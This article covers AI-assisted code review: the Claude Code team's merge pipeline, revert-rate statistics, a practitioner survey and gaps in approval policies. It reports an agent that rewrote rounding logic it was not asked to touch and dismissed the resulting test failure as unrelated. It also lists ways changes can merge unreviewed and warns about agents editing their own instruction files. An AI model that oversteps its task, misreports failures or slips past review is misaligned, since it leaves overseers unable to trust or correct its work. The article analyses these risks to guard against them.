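In the account that Wang and two colleagues published in October 2026, a typical change goes through these steps:

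1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that checks code against fixed rules), and shows the output. A second agent reviews the diff in a fresh session.
2. On every pull request, automated checks test the code on several platforms and try to build and package it. Any failure blocks the merge.
3. Several AI reviewers look for bugs, and other agents vote on each finding.
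4. A separate security review follows. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier reads the change and asks for approval from no one, one person or two people. Some paths always need a person.
6. The change joins a merge queue, where the checks run again with the change applied to the latest shared code. This can catch two changes that work separately but not together.
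7. New work starts behind a feature flag, a setting that turns it on or off without a new version. Anthropic's employees use it first, then customers who get the latest version, then those on a slower, stable channel.
8. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems. They can turn the flag off, correct the fault with another change or revert the original.

According to paddo, the code that a person must always review includes billing, the files that control automated checks, and the auto-updater, which installs new versions on users' machines. An agent's approval never counts as human review.

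The team measures the human time this takes by tracking people's approvals and comments and how long each pull request waits for a person. It also tracks reverts and incidents, and if those rise, the team concludes that it has only moved people's work from reviewing code to repairing it.

### Limiting and scoring the AI reviewer

Agents that review and correct one another's work don't necessarily stop. One of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ also describes a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

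Extra rounds of review can also damage working code. In an example from Imbue (2026), an AI reviewer asked only for more tests. An agent running a weaker model added them but also rewrote the rounding logic. An existing test then failed, and the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes.

A cap on review rounds could also cut off useful work. paddo, who sets no cap, describes a pull request in which each round found more refund bugs. Many were real, though the previous round's fixes may have introduced some of them. After the third round, it is therefore better to ask the author to rethink the change than to merge it as it stands.

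The Claude Code team also turns every past incident into a test case for its AI reviewer. The team keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the new version scores higher on these cases. In Ana's shop, the first case could be the delivery change that left the invoice wrong.

This score, unlike developers' reactions to comments, depends on whether the reviewer finds faults that did harm. But the test set includes only incidents that someone noticed, and it also needs correct changes to reveal false alarms.

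### Did the process work?

From June to September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. Suppose it merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5% of them, or 50. If it merged exactly twice as many in September and the share fell by exactly 40%, to 3%, it reverted 60:

change in the number of reverts = 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2

The number of reverts would have risen by a fifth even though each change had become less likely to need one. Both published figures are minimums, so the actual number may have risen or fallen. If merges exactly doubled, the number of reverts fell only if the share of changes reverted fell by more than half. That share better measures how reliable a change is, but the effect on users depends on the total number of faults.

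Several things other than the review process could have lowered the share:

- **Better models.** In a conversation on the blog of the programmer Simon Willison, Claude Code staff called Anthropic's Fable model a "step change" that could build many features in one attempt. A model that writes better code would lower the revert rate under any review process.
- **Smaller changes.** If the team split a faulty feature into four pull requests and reverted only one of them, the share would be 25% instead of 100%, with the same fault in the product.
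- **Other ways to recover.** Turning off a flag or fixing a fault with a new change isn't a revert. If the team did this more often in September than in June, its revert rate would have fallen without any fall in faults.
- **Less time to find faults.** Changes merged in late September had been in use for only a short time when the team published its results.

We can't use the figures to separate the effect of the process from these explanations. A better test would be to take changes that the classifier labels safe, assign a random half to a human reader, and compare the faults that turn up in each half over the next few months.

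Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has a similar result. ZURB reports that its AI-approved changes ship five times faster than human-approved ones and are reverted less often. But a risk score determines whether an AI or a human reviews each change. If the score works at all, changes sent to the AI should need fewer reverts even if the AI's review adds nothing.

Some harms also never lead to a revert. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code in which an agent that asked its user for input could carry on after 60 seconds without an answer. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, calls this a "misfeature". The timer could cause trouble even when it worked as designed, because some users wanted the agent to wait. If a team corrects such a decision with a new change, the revert rate stays the same. The rate also leaves out undiscovered data leaks, duplicated code and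 whatever the team no longer learns from review.

### What makes an agent's change worth a reviewer's time

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they decide which AI-written pull requests to review (*Who Pays the Review Cost?*). They recruited respondents through the AIDev dataset, other open-source projects and LinkedIn. Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests.

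One set of questions covered eight types of change, from low-risk cleanup to security-sensitive code. For each type, respondents rated how willing they would be to proceed without further explanation, once for a change by a person and once for a change by an AI. In both cases, they were to assume that the automated checks had passed. Comparing each person's two answers helps separate the effect of AI authorship from how strict that person is in general.

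Respondents wanted AI-written changes to have a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, testing beyond the automated checks, a contributor who answers questions and someone responsible for the code after the merge. When these were missing, reviewers were more likely to postpone the change, pass it on, examine it more suspiciously or reject it. They didn't reject changes just because an AI had written them. For newcomers, taking part visibly in the current review mattered more than a good reputation on their profile.

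Rahman and colleagues distinguish a correct change from a reviewable one. They call missing explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to do the work the contributor left out. For example, Ana's agent could fix the delivery rule correctly and still leave Ben to find out what the shop had promised its customers.

The pressure to choose is common. Of the respondents, 78% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% reported a moderate or significant increase. These are self-reports, and people who feel overwhelmed by agents' work may be more likely to answer the survey. The researchers found nearly 3,900 public email addresses for their invitations, and even if every response came by email, fewer than 7% of those addresses produced one. Respondents also described what they would do in a hypothetical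 scenario, which may differ from what they do when 30 pull requests are waiting.

### Open-source rules for agents' contributions

Open-source projects have more reason to be strict, since a stranger can submit an agent's work and never return. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. A later study of 281 policies found a similar pattern.

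Projects' reasons include limited review time, legal risk, and keeping a way for newcomers to learn. Some also want to be sure they are talking to someone who can answer for the code. Projects that adopted explicit policies had more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion in reviews, but they may have been better organised to begin with. Agents tend to ignore outright bans, so a written policy isn't enough.

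Strict rules can also keep out contributors a project wants. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 repositories and estimated that, as pressure from AI-generated contributions grew, the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Earlier research found that casual contributors were 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. A project that turns them away therefore loses little code at first, but it may lose people who would have become regular contributors.

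### Three changes to Ana's shop

Suppose agents prepare three changes for the shop. One corrects "recieve" to "receive" on the order page. Another lets customers save a wish list. The third refunds the delivery charge when a customer returns a whole order. The table shows who or what could do each of the four jobs of code review.

| Job | Spelling correction | Wish list | Refund of delivery charges |
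|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | A spelling check and a test that the page loads | AI review, tests of the whole feature and a trial by staff | AI review, a comparison of old and new refunds on past orders, and Ben |
| Knowledge transfer | Nobody needs to learn anything | Ben reads the main parts, before or after the merge | Ana and Ben both study the code before the merge |
| Norm enforcement | Automated checks | An AI reviewer for written conventions, and the team for whether the shop wants the feature | Ben, and whoever decides the refund policy |
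| Authorisation | A rule that Ben has approved in advance | Ben agrees to the plan and to switching the feature on | Ben approves the final version |

A spelling correction needs no human reader, but other changes to the same file may. Changing "free delivery from 50 euros" to "free delivery above 50 euros" also alters one word, but it changes what a shop promises its customers. A team should therefore exempt spelling corrections from human review rather than all text changes.

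The wish list can stay behind a flag while the staff try it, but the flag protects customers only from code that it controls. If the agent also altered a function that the basket uses, that change would take effect when merged. Ana could put changes to shared code in a separate pull request for Ben to review and merge the rest after an AI review.

A person should read the refund change. Reverting it wouldn't recover money the shop had already paid out. The change also gives Ana or an intruder an opportunity to steal. Testing the new code on last month's orders could show refunds that differ from the original amounts, but only someone who knows the refund policy can tell whether a difference is a mistake.

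### Preparing to merge code unread

Anthropic started offering its customers a similar way to sort changes, Claude Approvals, on 23 November 2026, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Ship*, reports. A team writes a policy file with rules for different parts of its code. If several rules apply to a change, the strictest one counts. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* gives the example of asking for two people on billing code and one on sample data for tests. The documentation also lists ways in which a change can merge even though nobody but its author has looked at it:

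- The check blocks a merge only if the team makes it a required check on GitHub.
- The author can be one of the people a rule asks for. A rule asking for two people may therefore get only one independent reader, and a rule asking for one may get none.
- If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can be that approval.
- A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start an AI review by itself, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

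The policy also can't take the results of automated checks into account, so the team has to keep those as a separate requirement.

Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, supports the idea but criticises the permissive starter policy for leaving the files that steer agents unguarded. An agent that can change its own instructions without human review can affect every later change. The policy file needs the same protection, because it determines who must review a change. Anthropic's /ship command, which opens a pull request and works through the responses, is stricter and won't commit changes to files that set rules, according to Osmani (2026) in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*.

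Mawer also recommends letting classifiers add reviewers but never remove them, because adding a reviewer unnecessarily only wastes some of that person's time, while wrongly removing one may let a serious fault through. The Claude Code team gives its classifier more freedom by letting it waive approval for changes outside the protected paths. A team without much experience should start with Mawer's rule and exempt from human review only narrow kinds of change that people have chosen.

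Before enforcing a policy, a team can run it in Anthropic's "observe mode", which shows what the policy would decide but normally doesn't block anything. People keep reviewing as before, and the team looks at what they find in the changes the policy would have let through. If Ben keeps finding wrong charges in those changes, the policy isn't ready.

Once a team starts merging changes unread, someone should still read a random sample of them. If a reviewer reads 100 such changes carefully and finds no serious fault, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because a sample of 100 would then be clean about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 2,000 unread changes a month, that rate would mean 60 serious faults. The team also needs a quick way to undo a change, someone to notice when one goes wrong, and a named person responsible for repairing it.

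### Who should be cautious about the Claude Code results

The Claude Code team has advantages that most teams lack. Its company makes the model, and its employees use the product before customers do, so they can notice faults that no reviewer found. At Ana's shop, few people place real orders every day, and a wrong delivery charge reaches customers immediately. The Claude Code team has also collected past incidents it can use to test its reviewer. A team that is just starting has had no incidents or hasn't recorded them.

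Companies that maintain old software with few tests should be especially careful, because running that software provides less evidence that a change is safe. So should companies whose software can cause harm that can't be undone, as when a medical device gives a wrong dose. Anthropic sells the kind of review it describes, so it has an interest in presenting the results favorably.

An open-source project can copy the automated checks and the staged release, but it can less easily copy the responsibility that employees have for what they merge. If the person who launched an agent disappears after the merge, a maintainer has to repair code that no one on the project has read.
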